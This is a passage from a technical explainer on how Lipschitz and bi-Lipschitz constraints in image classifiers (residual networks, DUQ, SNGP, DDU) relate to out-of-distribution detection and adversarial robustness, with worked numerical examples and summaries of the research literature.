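With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 1.5, an OOD input must be more than three times as far from the training data as familiar inputs are. Near OOD inputs can be as close to the training data as new images of familiar kinds, so they may not be far enough away even if the extractor preserves distances perfectly.

### Why residual blocks preserve distances

Many image classifiers consist mostly of residual blocks, which compute f(x) = x + g(x), where g is a short chain of layers. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant a below 1. For any inputs u and v,

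f(u) − f(v) = (u − v) + (g(u) − g(v)).

The second bracket has length at most a‖u − v‖. It lengthens the first bracket most if both point the same way, and shortens it most if they point in opposite ways. Therefore

(1 − a) · ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ (1 + a) · ‖u − v‖.

With a = 0.5, two inputs that are 2 apart have outputs between 1 and 3 apart. The function g(x) = −0.5x reaches the lower limit for every pair of inputs, and g(x) = 0.5x reaches the upper one.

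The lower limit exists only because the block adds x to g(x). A plain layer with a spectral norm of 0.5 can still erase some differences between inputs, so spectral normalisation prevents feature collapse only when combined with the residual structure.

Liu and colleagues adapt this result from work by Bartlett, Evans and Long. They state it for a ≤ 1, but at a = 1 the lower factor is zero, so the bound no longer guarantees that different inputs stay apart. For example, g(x) = −x has Lipschitz constant 1 and makes f(x) zero for every input.

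When a network chains several blocks, their factors multiply. For ten blocks, the limits are as follows.

| Constant a of each g | Lower factor, (1 − a)¹⁰ | Upper factor, (1 + a)¹⁰ | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | about 6 trillion |

At a = 0.5, the result allows distances to shrink to a thousandth of their size or grow 58-fold. By the earlier calculation, it guarantees separate features only for OOD inputs about 59,000 times as far from the training data as familiar inputs are. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart. For the guarantee to apply, familiar test images would therefore have to lie within 0.001 of a training image, which is closer than two images that differ by one step in a single colour value.

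These figures are worst cases, since different blocks need not shrink the same differences. But they show that the proof guarantees little for a deep network, because it rules out exact collapse but still allows near collapse. Reducing *a* tightens the limits, but then each block does little more than copy its input, which leaves the network less capacity to learn.

### DUQ

Three methods put the idea into practice, and each gives a detection score after a single pass through one network. Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the earliest, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), in 2020. It gives each class a centroid, a reference vector that training updates as the features change. To classify a new image, DUQ

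1. computes the image's feature vector;
2. measures the distance d from this vector to each class centroid;
3. converts each distance into a similarity with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how fast the similarity falls;
4. predicts the class with the nearest centroid, and treats the image as OOD if even that centroid is too far away.

With σ = 1, an image at distance 0.5 from the dog centroid and 3 from the cat centroid has similarities of 0.88 and 0.01 to them, so DUQ classifies it as a dog. An image at distance 3 or more from every centroid has similarities of at most about 0.01, so DUQ flags it as unfamiliar.

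To prevent feature collapse, DUQ adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the training loss. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, give the general form of such penalties as

λ · (‖∇f(x)‖² − K²)²,

averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, K is the desired gradient length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With K = 1 and λ = 1, a gradient of length 1.5 costs 1.56 and a gradient of length 0.2 costs 0.92. The penalty therefore discourages the function from being too flat as well as too steep.

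However, a gradient of the right length does not rule out collapse. The function that keeps x₁ and drops x₂ has gradient (1, 0), which has length 1 everywhere, so this penalty with K = 1 is zero. The penalty only ensures that the output responds to some change in the input, not to every change. The training program also evaluates the penalty only at certain inputs, and OOD inputs may lie elsewhere.

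Postels and colleagues note that the penalty takes a lot of computation, because training has to differentiate the gradient again with respect to the network's weights. Liu and colleagues object that it works poorly for residual networks, because requiring x + g(x) to have a gradient of length 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block merely copies its input.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that DUQ also confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. If two centroids are 6 apart, an ambiguous handwritten digit halfway between them is 3 from each. Its highest similarity is 0.01, the same as for an unfamiliar image 3 from its nearest centroid.

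### SNGP

Liu and colleagues proposed SNGP, short for Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, later in 2020. It changes a residual network in two ways.

The first change is spectral normalisation inside the residual blocks. After each training step, the program estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen bound c, scales the matrix so that its estimated norm equals c. If c is below 1 and the estimates are accurate, the result for residual blocks applies.

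The second change replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before training, the process gives the score at any feature vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores at two feature vectors a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2), the same RBF kernel that DUQ uses. A training example reduces the uncertainty at its own feature vector, and the correlation extends this effect to nearby vectors. After a single noise-free example, the variance at distance d is

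1 − exp(−d²).

This is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Far from all training features, every class's mean score returns to 0 and every variance returns to its maximum. The softmax prediction is then uniform, as it should be according to the worst-case argument.

An exact Gaussian process would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every training example. For 50,000 training images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries. SNGP uses an approximation instead:

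1. It multiplies the feature vector by a fixed random matrix, adds fixed random shifts and takes the cosine of each result. This produces a vector Φ of 1,024 numbers, scaled so that the inner product of two such vectors approximates exp(−d²/2).
2. It learns linear weights β that turn Φ into class scores, by ordinary training.
3. In the last pass through the training data, it adds up p(1 − p)ΦΦᵀ over all training examples for each class, where p is the predicted probability of that class. It then adds the identity matrix and inverts the result to obtain a matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain the weights are.
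4. For a new image, it computes each class's mean score Φᵀβ and variance ΦᵀΣΦ.
5. It draws ten sets of scores with these means and variances, applies softmax to each set and averages the results.

The variance is small when Φ resembles the vectors of many training examples, and larger otherwise. Only the last layer involves random draws, so the image passes through the rest of the network once. Liu and colleagues (2022) report that the cosines cause periodic artefacts, so the uncertainty does not rise perfectly smoothly with distance.

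For detection, the original SNGP uses the score

K / (K + Σₖ exp(sₖ)),

where sₖ is the score of class k and a high value means "unfamiliar". With ten classes, it is 0.5 if all the class scores are 0, and 0.0005 if one is 10 and the rest are 0. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. This detection score also depends on their size, which falls as the features move away from the training data.

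A toy example in the 2022 paper shows why SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process. The training data form two interlocking crescents in the plane, known as two moons, and a separate cluster serves as OOD data. An ordinary network places the features of familiar and OOD points close together. Adding only spectral normalisation improves the features, but the ordinary last layer remains confident far from the data. A network with only the Gaussian process is also confident in some places far from the data, especially near the OOD cluster. The network with both parts is unsure everywhere except near the crescents. Liu and colleagues draw the features with t-SNE, which flattens them into two dimensions but does not preserve distances, so their maps of the network's confidence are better evidence than the drawings of its features.

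### DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues ask whether a well-constrained feature extractor makes the special last layers of DUQ and SNGP unnecessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax layer. It has four steps:

1. Train the network with the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Pass the training images through the finished network and record their feature vectors.
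3. For each class, compute the mean and covariance of its feature vectors, which define a Gaussian distribution.
4. For a new image, add up the densities of these Gaussians at its feature vector, weighted by how common each class is. A low total marks the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose two equally common classes have one-dimensional features with means of 0 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The density at 5 is then about 130,000 times lower than at 0. With several dimensions, the density also depends on the covariance, so a departure of a given size lowers it more in directions where the class varies little.

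DDU uses the softmax output to measure ambiguity and the density only to measure unfamiliarity. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should have uncertain softmax probabilities but a familiar feature vector. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that the softmax probabilities for an unfamiliar image may be certain or uncertain, depending on the training run.

| Method | How it limits distortion | Last layer in training | Detection score |
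|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Two-sided gradient penalty | Kernel similarity to class centroids | Distance to the nearest centroid |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation in residual blocks | Approximate Gaussian process | Size of the class scores |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation in residual blocks | Softmax | Density of Gaussians fitted after training |

Postels and colleagues contrast these three methods with others that counter collapse without relying on a distance between inputs. One adds a second branch to the network that reconstructs the input from the features, which encourages the extractor to keep information that the classifier does not need.

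### The link to adversarial robustness

Liu and colleagues took the upper limit in the bi-Lipschitz condition partly from research on adversarial robustness. In 2020, they cited that research for the claim that an upper limit keeps features from changing too much in response to meaningless pixel changes, while a lower limit keeps them sensitive to meaningful ones. They argued that a bi-Lipschitz feature extractor would therefore usually preserve meaningful distances, not just distances between pixel values.

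But the condition doesn't distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones. With spectral normalisation, both limits apply to Euclidean distance, so they are the same for a change of shape and a patch of noise that move the image equally far. Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022. Suppose the meaningful difference between two images is ρ times their pixel distance. If the extractor preserves at least L₁ of the pixel distance, it preserves at least L₁/ρ of the meaningful difference. With L₁ = 0.5 and ρ = 20, L₁/ρ is only 0.025. Some protection remains, but it is weakest where ρ is large and a small pixel change alters the meaning a great deal, as adding the word "not" does in language.

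Rosca and colleagues argue more broadly that smoothness, by which they mean limited sensitivity to changes in the input, helps with several problems, including robustness to adversarial attacks, uncertainty about unfamiliar data, and accuracy on new data. For robustness, they rely on the certified radius given by the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. For uncertainty, their main evidence is SNGP itself. Their paper therefore shows that researchers in 2020 saw smoothness as a way to improve both robustness and detection, but it adds little independent evidence that smoothness improves detection.

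They also warn that a constant function is very smooth but useless, so they recommend limiting variation from below as well as above. They consider it wasteful to make a network smooth in regions that contain no data. In a toy experiment, they found that spectral normalisation with a bound of 1 severely reduced accuracy, while a gradient penalty around the training data did not. But regions without training data matter for OOD detection, because unfamiliar inputs may come from them. A penalty that acts only near the training data does not prevent the network from collapsing inputs elsewhere.

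The two uses also differ in the size of the constants. Ten residual blocks with a = 0.5 satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition, but their upper factor is 58. Even if the last layer had a constant of 1, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 10/(√2 × 58), or 0.12. A network can therefore satisfy both sides of the condition and have only weak robustness guarantees.

### Why a network that reduces dimension cannot be bi-Lipschitz

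The residual result assumes that a block's input and output have the same number of dimensions, but image classifiers usually reduce this number. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and SNGP's Gaussian process for that dataset works on only 128. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n dimensions is bi-Lipschitz.

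The proof by Smith and colleagues uses topology. A bi-Lipschitz function is continuous, never sends two different inputs to the same output, and has a continuous inverse. No such function can map a space into one with fewer dimensions. They say earlier work on these methods overlooked this fact, though they do not claim it is new mathematics.

Counting points shows why the two bounds conflict for a function from the plane to a line. A square with sides of 10 holds about a million grid points spaced 0.01 apart. If L₁ = 0.5, their outputs must be at least 0.005 apart, so they take up at least 5,000 units of the line. But no two points in the square are more than 14.2 apart, so if L₂ = 1.5, all the outputs must fit within about 21 units. A larger L₂ does not help, because a fine enough grid would still need more of the line than L₂ allows.

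Smith and colleagues also describe how to find pairs of inputs that collapse. When an input x changes slightly, the output of a smooth network changes by approximately J times the input change, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian at x. If the network has n inputs and m outputs, with m smaller than n, J sends at least n − m independent directions to zero. An extractor that maps 3,072 values to 128 therefore has at least 2,944 such directions. A step of length ε in one of them changes the features by an amount of order ε², rather than ε. The procedure takes such a step, recomputes J at the new point and repeats, choosing directions so that the steps do not cancel out.

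Suppose each step of length ε changes the features by ε², and the path has length 10. With steps of 0.1, the path takes 100 steps, and the features change by at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. With steps of 0.001, it takes 10,000 steps, and the features change by at most 0.01. The input can therefore move a long way while the features barely change.

The theorem concerns functions on the whole space of possible inputs, but natural images fill only a tiny part of it. Liu and colleagues noted in 2020 that a mapping can roughly preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. Dropping a coordinate, for example, changes no distances if all the inputs have the same value there. This argument for reducing dimension is weaker for OOD detection than for classification, because OOD inputs need not share the structure of the training images. In the two-coordinate example, dropping x₂ distorts distances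 little as long as x₂ stays between −1 and 1, but it hides how far (1, 50) is from inputs in that range.

The two moons example does not test this problem. Its network takes two input coordinates and has 128 units in each layer, so it never has to use fewer dimensions than the input has. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues state that the residual result requires equal dimensions and cite Smith and colleagues on the loss of information. They call strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable", since a classifier also has to discard some detail to perform well on new data, and they state approximate preservation as their goal instead.

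### Which differences survive downsampling

Because the bi-Lipschitz proof does not apply to these image networks, Smith and colleagues look for another reason why spectral normalisation might help. They describe images by frequency, where low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail.

The layers that shrink an image inside a network are equivalent to an operation at full resolution followed by decimation, which keeps only every nth pixel. Decimation can make different patterns identical. For example, keeping every second pixel turns both the alternating row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 1. The first row alternates too quickly for the smaller image to represent. Slower changes survive because, by the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a sampled signal can represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate.

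Two images therefore remain distinguishable after decimation if they differ in their low frequencies. Smith and colleagues then ask whether the residual blocks before the decimation preserve such differences. They consider the operations inside g one by one:

- A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor. It can weaken a frequency, but cannot turn it into another one.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel and adds a constant, leaves the relative strength of all frequencies above zero unchanged.
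- A ReLU sets some pixels to zero, which mixes frequencies. Smith and colleagues prove that if low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, this mixing cannot increase the low-frequency part of the difference.

If g as a whole also has a Lipschitz constant below 1, it shrinks the low-frequency part of the difference. The argument for residual blocks then applies to low frequencies alone. The block adds the original difference to a smaller one, which cannot cancel it completely. The block therefore preserves at least a fixed positive fraction of low-frequency distances, and decimation does not remove them. A network that halves the resolution twice can preserve frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum in this way.

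This result fits the idea that spectral normalisation helps a network distinguish images with different overall shapes. It does not extend to images that differ mainly in fine texture. It also requires low frequencies to dominate the difference between two images at every layer before a downsampling step, not just at the input. This condition is hard to check, and Smith and colleagues have not proved that it holds. They doubt that anyone can without further assumptions about the network, but suspect that the result may still hold when images mildly violate the condition.

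Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis to support the claim that spectral normalisation makes networks bi-Lipschitz. That claim overstates the analysis, because the same paper proves that a network that reduces dimension cannot be bi-Lipschitz. The analysis supports distance preservation only for some pairs of images and some frequencies.

### Bounds above 1

Both the residual result and the frequency analysis require g to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. Smith and colleagues observe that larger bounds perform better in most work on these methods. For image classification, Liu and colleagues set the bound c on each convolution to 6. If g contains two such convolutions, multiplying their bounds gives an upper bound of 36 on g's constant.

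A bound above 1 gives no useful lower limit. For a = 6, the inequality guarantees only that the distance between two outputs is at least −5 times the distance between the inputs, which is true of any function. The residual layer x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|, from the discussion of what constrained networks can represent, has a g with a constant of 2 and sends 3 and −3 to the same output. This layer never stretches distances, so even limiting the whole block's Lipschitz constant to 1 would not have prevented it from mapping different inputs to the same output.

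Liu and colleagues set the bound c to 6 because smaller bounds reduced accuracy. They recommend trying several values and keeping the smallest that does not harm accuracy. They suggest that their version of spectral normalisation does not precisely control the true spectral norm of a convolution, and that other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, can rescale a layer in unexpected ways. The nominal bound of 6 is therefore a poor guide to the actual Lipschitz constant of g, which could be above or below 1.

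They acknowledge in their conclusion that this leaves a gap between the theory and the method. They ask whether spectral normalisation controls convolutions precisely enough, or whether there is "an alternative mechanism at play". They also note that a constant below 1 is sufficient for the bi-Lipschitz condition but not necessary. A block with a larger constant may still preserve distances, but the residual proof no longer applies.

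## When does a small Lipschitz constant help robustness but not detection?

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. This is enough to certify a radius around an input within which the prediction stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will score OOD inputs differently from familiar ones.

### Stability without detection

Suppose a classifier gives every image a score of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Its Lipschitz constant is 0, and no perturbation can change its answer. But every familiar image ties with every OOD image, so its AUROC for detection is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. This classifier has no practical use, but the extractor that keeps x₁ and drops x₂ classifies its training data perfectly, and its output is also unaffected by any change in x₂.

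Trained image networks also ignore large changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018): the output stays the same although the input has changed in a way that matters for the task. They demonstrated it with an invertible network, whose output has as many numbers as its input, so that one can run it backwards and recover the image. A few of the output numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. To construct an example, they

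1. passed two images, A and B, through the network;
2. combined A's class scores with B's remaining numbers;
3. ran the network backwards on this combination to get a new image.

The new image looks like B but has exactly A's class scores. On ImageNet, the picture could change completely while all thousand class probabilities stayed the same. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. A step-by-step search also found such images for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, although their scores matched only approximately.

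Any detection score that depends only on the class scores, such as softmax confidence, is the same for A and the new image. The information missing from the class scores may still be elsewhere in the network. In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers the first one ignored, did not have this weakness.

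They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which gives the network no reason to use more clues once a few are enough to predict the label. Their alternative loss adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the network to make that prediction impossible. All clues to the label then have to enter the class scores. This might not be enough for OOD detection, since an unfamiliar object may differ from the training images in ways unrelated to the training classes.

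Jacobsen and colleagues did not need a Lipschitz constraint to produce excessive invariance, so a small constant is not its only cause.

### When robustness covers meaningful changes

Training for robustness can make a classifier too invariant. For a given image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would put in another class. If a certified radius is larger than ε*, the certificate also covers that other image and guarantees a wrong answer there. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, but that robust networks may still classify as a 3.

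They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by altering each digit to look more like a similar digit of another class. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), people changed their label for 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers made the changes by hand, people changed their label for 88% of the digits.

The researchers then tested a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at this limit on these images. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same, and the right label had changed for many of these images.

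Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. On the digits whose label people had changed at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did, although there were only about 20 such digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also reports that classifiers trained for robustness are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

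This does not show that a detector would miss the changes. Tramèr and colleagues measured the predicted labels and point out that internal vectors can behave differently. They cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make a robust network give nearly the same class scores to images with different true labels. A detector that uses those scores, or the features before them, might still notice a change that leaves the predicted label the same.

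Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.4 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11.2, far more than the certified radii for photographs in the earlier table, which range from 0.14 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks could resist such large changes. They expect the same conflict on other images once networks become robust enough.

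### Confidence far from the training data

A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast a score can rise, but not how high it can get. Suppose the training data are the points 1 and −1 on a line, one from each class, and the network's score is f(x) = x, with Lipschitz constant 1. The logistic function, which is softmax for two classes, turns this score into a confidence of

1 / (1 + exp(−|x|)).

The confidence is 0.73 at both training points and above 0.9999 at x = 10, which is nine units from the nearest training point. A detector based on confidence would rank this OOD input as more in-distribution than either training point.

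The certified radius has the same fault. For a single score it is |f(x)|/L, which is 1 at the training points and 10 at x = 10. The certificate at 10 is valid, since the prediction changes only at 0. But a large radius shows only that an input is far from the decision boundary, and OOD inputs can be farther from it than any training image. If an animal classifier labels a car "horse" by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that the label stays "horse" for every image within the certified radius.

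In a network with Lipschitz constant L, moving an input a distance d changes the gap between two class scores by at most √2 · L · d. Two-class confidence reaches 99.9% when the gap is 6.9, so an input on the decision boundary has to move at least 4.9/L to reach that confidence. For L = 1, this is less than a tenth of the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images. A much smaller L would keep far-away inputs from reaching 99.9%, but it would also lower the confidence on ordinary images.

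*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that nearly all ReLU networks have this problem. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. As α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the score with the highest rate grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same linear function in any region. A smaller Lipschitz constant only means that α has to be larger to reach a given confidence.

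The theorem does not directly apply to images, because their values cannot grow beyond 1. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by increasing values of α until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median α needed was 8.1. When they then clipped the images to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

Adding noise images to the training data and penalising the network's confidence on them reduced this overconfidence. For each noise image, the training program searched for a nearby version on which the network was most confident, and penalised the confidence on that version. The method had almost no effect on accuracy. The table gives results for the CIFAR-10 network, where "altered noise" is noise changed by a search to raise the network's confidence.

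| OOD images | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Altered noise | 0.035 | 0.999 |

Here a limit on sensitivity does help detection, because it keeps confidence low around inputs where it is already low. The method did not improve detection of CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like the training images rather than noise. It also did not remove the problem that the theorem describes, since the network still became 99.9% confident when the noise was strong enough, though the median factor at which this happened rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

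### Why a distance-based output avoids this

Hein and colleagues also prove that confidence does fall far from the data if the class scores are sums of radial basis functions, the kernels that DUQ and SNGP use. For the two training points above, such a score could be

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²).

At x = 1 this is 0.98, and the confidence is again 0.73. At x = 10 both terms are nearly zero, so the confidence is 0.50. The new function has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.5, larger than that of f(x) = x. It is the better detector because its score depends on the distance to the training points rather than to the decision boundary.

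For K classes, each score is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), one for each training input xₗ. The theorem gives a distance beyond which every class probability lies within ε of 1/K:

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

Here r is the distance to the nearest training input, and A is the largest sum, for any pair of classes, of the absolute differences between their weights over all training inputs. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, r must be at least 2.16. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%.

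The theorem uses distances between inputs, while DUQ and SNGP use distances between features, so the theorem does not guarantee that they avoid feature collapse. A distance-based output also weakens certificates far from the data. At x = 10, the new score and the certified radius are both almost zero, although the prediction still changes only at x = 0.

### A ceiling on separation

Even a well-chosen score cannot separate familiar inputs from OOD inputs by more than its Lipschitz constant allows. The exact limit involves the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions P and Q, which is the smallest average distance that one has to move the inputs in P to turn it into Q. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, define it through couplings, which are ways to pair the inputs u of P with the inputs v of Q:

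W₁(P, Q) = the smallest possible average of ‖u − v‖ over all couplings.

For example, let P put equal weight on the points 0 and 1, and let Q put equal weight on 2 and 3. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives an average distance of 2, and no other coupling gives a smaller one, so W₁ = 2.

Now take any score s with Lipschitz constant L. Within each pair, the two scores differ by at most L‖u − v‖. Averaging over all pairs of the cheapest coupling gives

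|mean of s on P − mean of s on Q| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q).

In the example, the mean values of a score with L = 0.5 can differ by at most 1.

If s is a classifier's loss, the inequality is a guarantee of robustness. Cranko and colleagues show that, when the labels stay fixed, the average loss on any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original one is at most

the original average loss + ρ · L,

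where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. If the original loss is 0.30, L is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the loss cannot exceed 0.40. This covers adversarial attacks as well, since an attacker who moves each input by at most ε creates a distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the original.

If s is a detection score, the same inequality limits detection. If the loss and the detection score have the same Lipschitz constant, a shift too small to raise the average loss much is also too small to change the average detection score much. But the inequality applies to each function separately, so a system can combine a class score that hardly reacts to a shift with a detection score that reacts strongly.

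The gap between the means does not determine the AUROC, which also depends on the spread of the scores. Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0.5 apart. The difference between a random familiar score and a random OOD score is then normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

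Φ(0.5 / √2) = Φ(0.354) ≈ 0.64,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the same gap and a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC would be 0.9998.

### Rescaling changes nothing

Dividing all the scores by ten lowers the Lipschitz constant but affects neither detection nor robustness. So a smaller constant does not by itself make detection harder, though the ceiling seems to imply that it does.

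| | Original scores | Scores divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gap between mean detection scores | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of detection scores | 1 | 0.1 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Classification margin | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Certified radius | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Dividing a function by a positive constant preserves the order of its scores and the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, so the value of L alone gives no information about AUROC or certified radius. A Lipschitz constraint affects detection only if training under it changes the function's shape, not just its scale.

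Rescaling the class scores before computing softmax confidence can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose that in a ten-class problem, the top class of image A leads one rival by 1 and the others by a huge amount, while the top class of image B leads all nine rivals by 1.5. The confidences are 73% for A and 33% for B. Multiplying all class scores by ten brings both close to 100%, but B's is now slightly higher. The predictions and certified radii stay the same, but the AUROC may change.

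A large gap relative to L does not guarantee good detection either. For example, suppose in-distribution and OOD inputs are both normally distributed in the plane. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 5 higher for the OOD inputs. The second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean is 1 higher for the OOD inputs.

| Detection score | Lipschitz constant | Gap between means | Gap relative to spread | AUROC |
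|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Second coordinate | 1 | 1 | 10 | nearly 1 |

The Wasserstein-1 distance, which limits the gap, is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. The first coordinate almost reaches this limit but is still a poor detector, while the second reaches only a fifth of it and is almost perfect, because detection depends on the gap relative to the spread.

### When features occupy only the class subspace

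Trained networks often keep most of their feature variation in the directions that separate the classes. For C classes, the class means span at most C − 1 dimensions. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this concentration is especially strong when all training images come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. The features that mark an image as a tissue slide are the same in every class, so they do not help the network predict the label. In a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights, the best feature extractor keeps the class direction and drops all others. An OOD input that differs from an in-distribution input only in the dropped directions then has the same features.

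Their theorem covers softmax confidence and the energy score, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of e to the power of each class score. They divide each feature vector into a part inside the class subspace and a part outside it, and assume that

- the outside part is small, with a typical length of at most τ;
- the inside parts of familiar and OOD inputs differ by at most ε;
- the last layer, with weight matrix W, multiplies the outside part by at most η.

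The Wasserstein-1 distance between the energy scores of familiar and OOD inputs is then at most

‖W‖ · ε + η · τ,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. For softmax confidence, the second term doubles. The proof uses an upper Lipschitz limit at each step. The last layer can stretch the inside difference by at most ‖W‖ and the outside difference by at most η, and the energy score never changes by more than the class scores do. With ‖W‖ = 1, ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the energy scores of the two groups are at most 0.06 apart.

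However, a small absolute distance does not prove that detection fails, because detection depends on the distance relative to the spread of the scores. Dividing every score by ten shrinks the distance but leaves detection unchanged. If the energy scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, a gap of 0.06 would give an AUROC of almost 1. Yang and colleagues present their bounds as a diagnosis of why scores fail, and do not claim that the bounds are tight.

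Their experiments suggest that the features still differ slightly between OOD and familiar images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain collections, six of which showed severe collapse into the class subspace. In 28 of 30 training runs on those six, OOD images still had larger components outside the subspace than familiar images did. The Mahalanobis distance can pick up this difference because it measures how far a feature vector is from a class mean relative to the spread in each direction. On images from other domains, it had an average AUROC of 0.912, against 0.817 for energy and 0.810 for softmax confidence. But practical versions limit how much they magnify directions with very little spread, so they too can miss a difference that is small enough.

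Yang and colleagues also changed the training. They used DINOv2, a model trained on a wide range of images, to compute a feature vector for each training image, then removed the directions that separate the classes. They trained the network to predict both the label and what remained of the vector. This raised the average AUROC from 0.912 to 0.956 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.817 to 0.854 for energy. Unseen classes from the same domain remained difficult to detect, with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.776 after the change.

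### Pixel distance is not difference in meaning

All the limits so far assume a measure of distance, which for images is usually the distance between pixel values. Brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by adding 0.1 to every value moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5 and leaves its meaning unchanged. Replacing a small object that covers 8 by 8 pixels changes only 192 values. If each changes by 0.3, the photograph moves 4.2, although it may now belong to another class.

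The same happens with larger photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, which changed the picture by a pixel distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would miss the pineapple, and one that reacted to every such change would also react to the noise. A detector that flagged images by their pixel distance from the training data would treat the pineapple picture and the noisy picture alike, however well the network preserved that distance.

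One would need a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because with it and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. For detection, the distance would also have to separate the training classes from unlabelled classes.

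### Measuring distance between features

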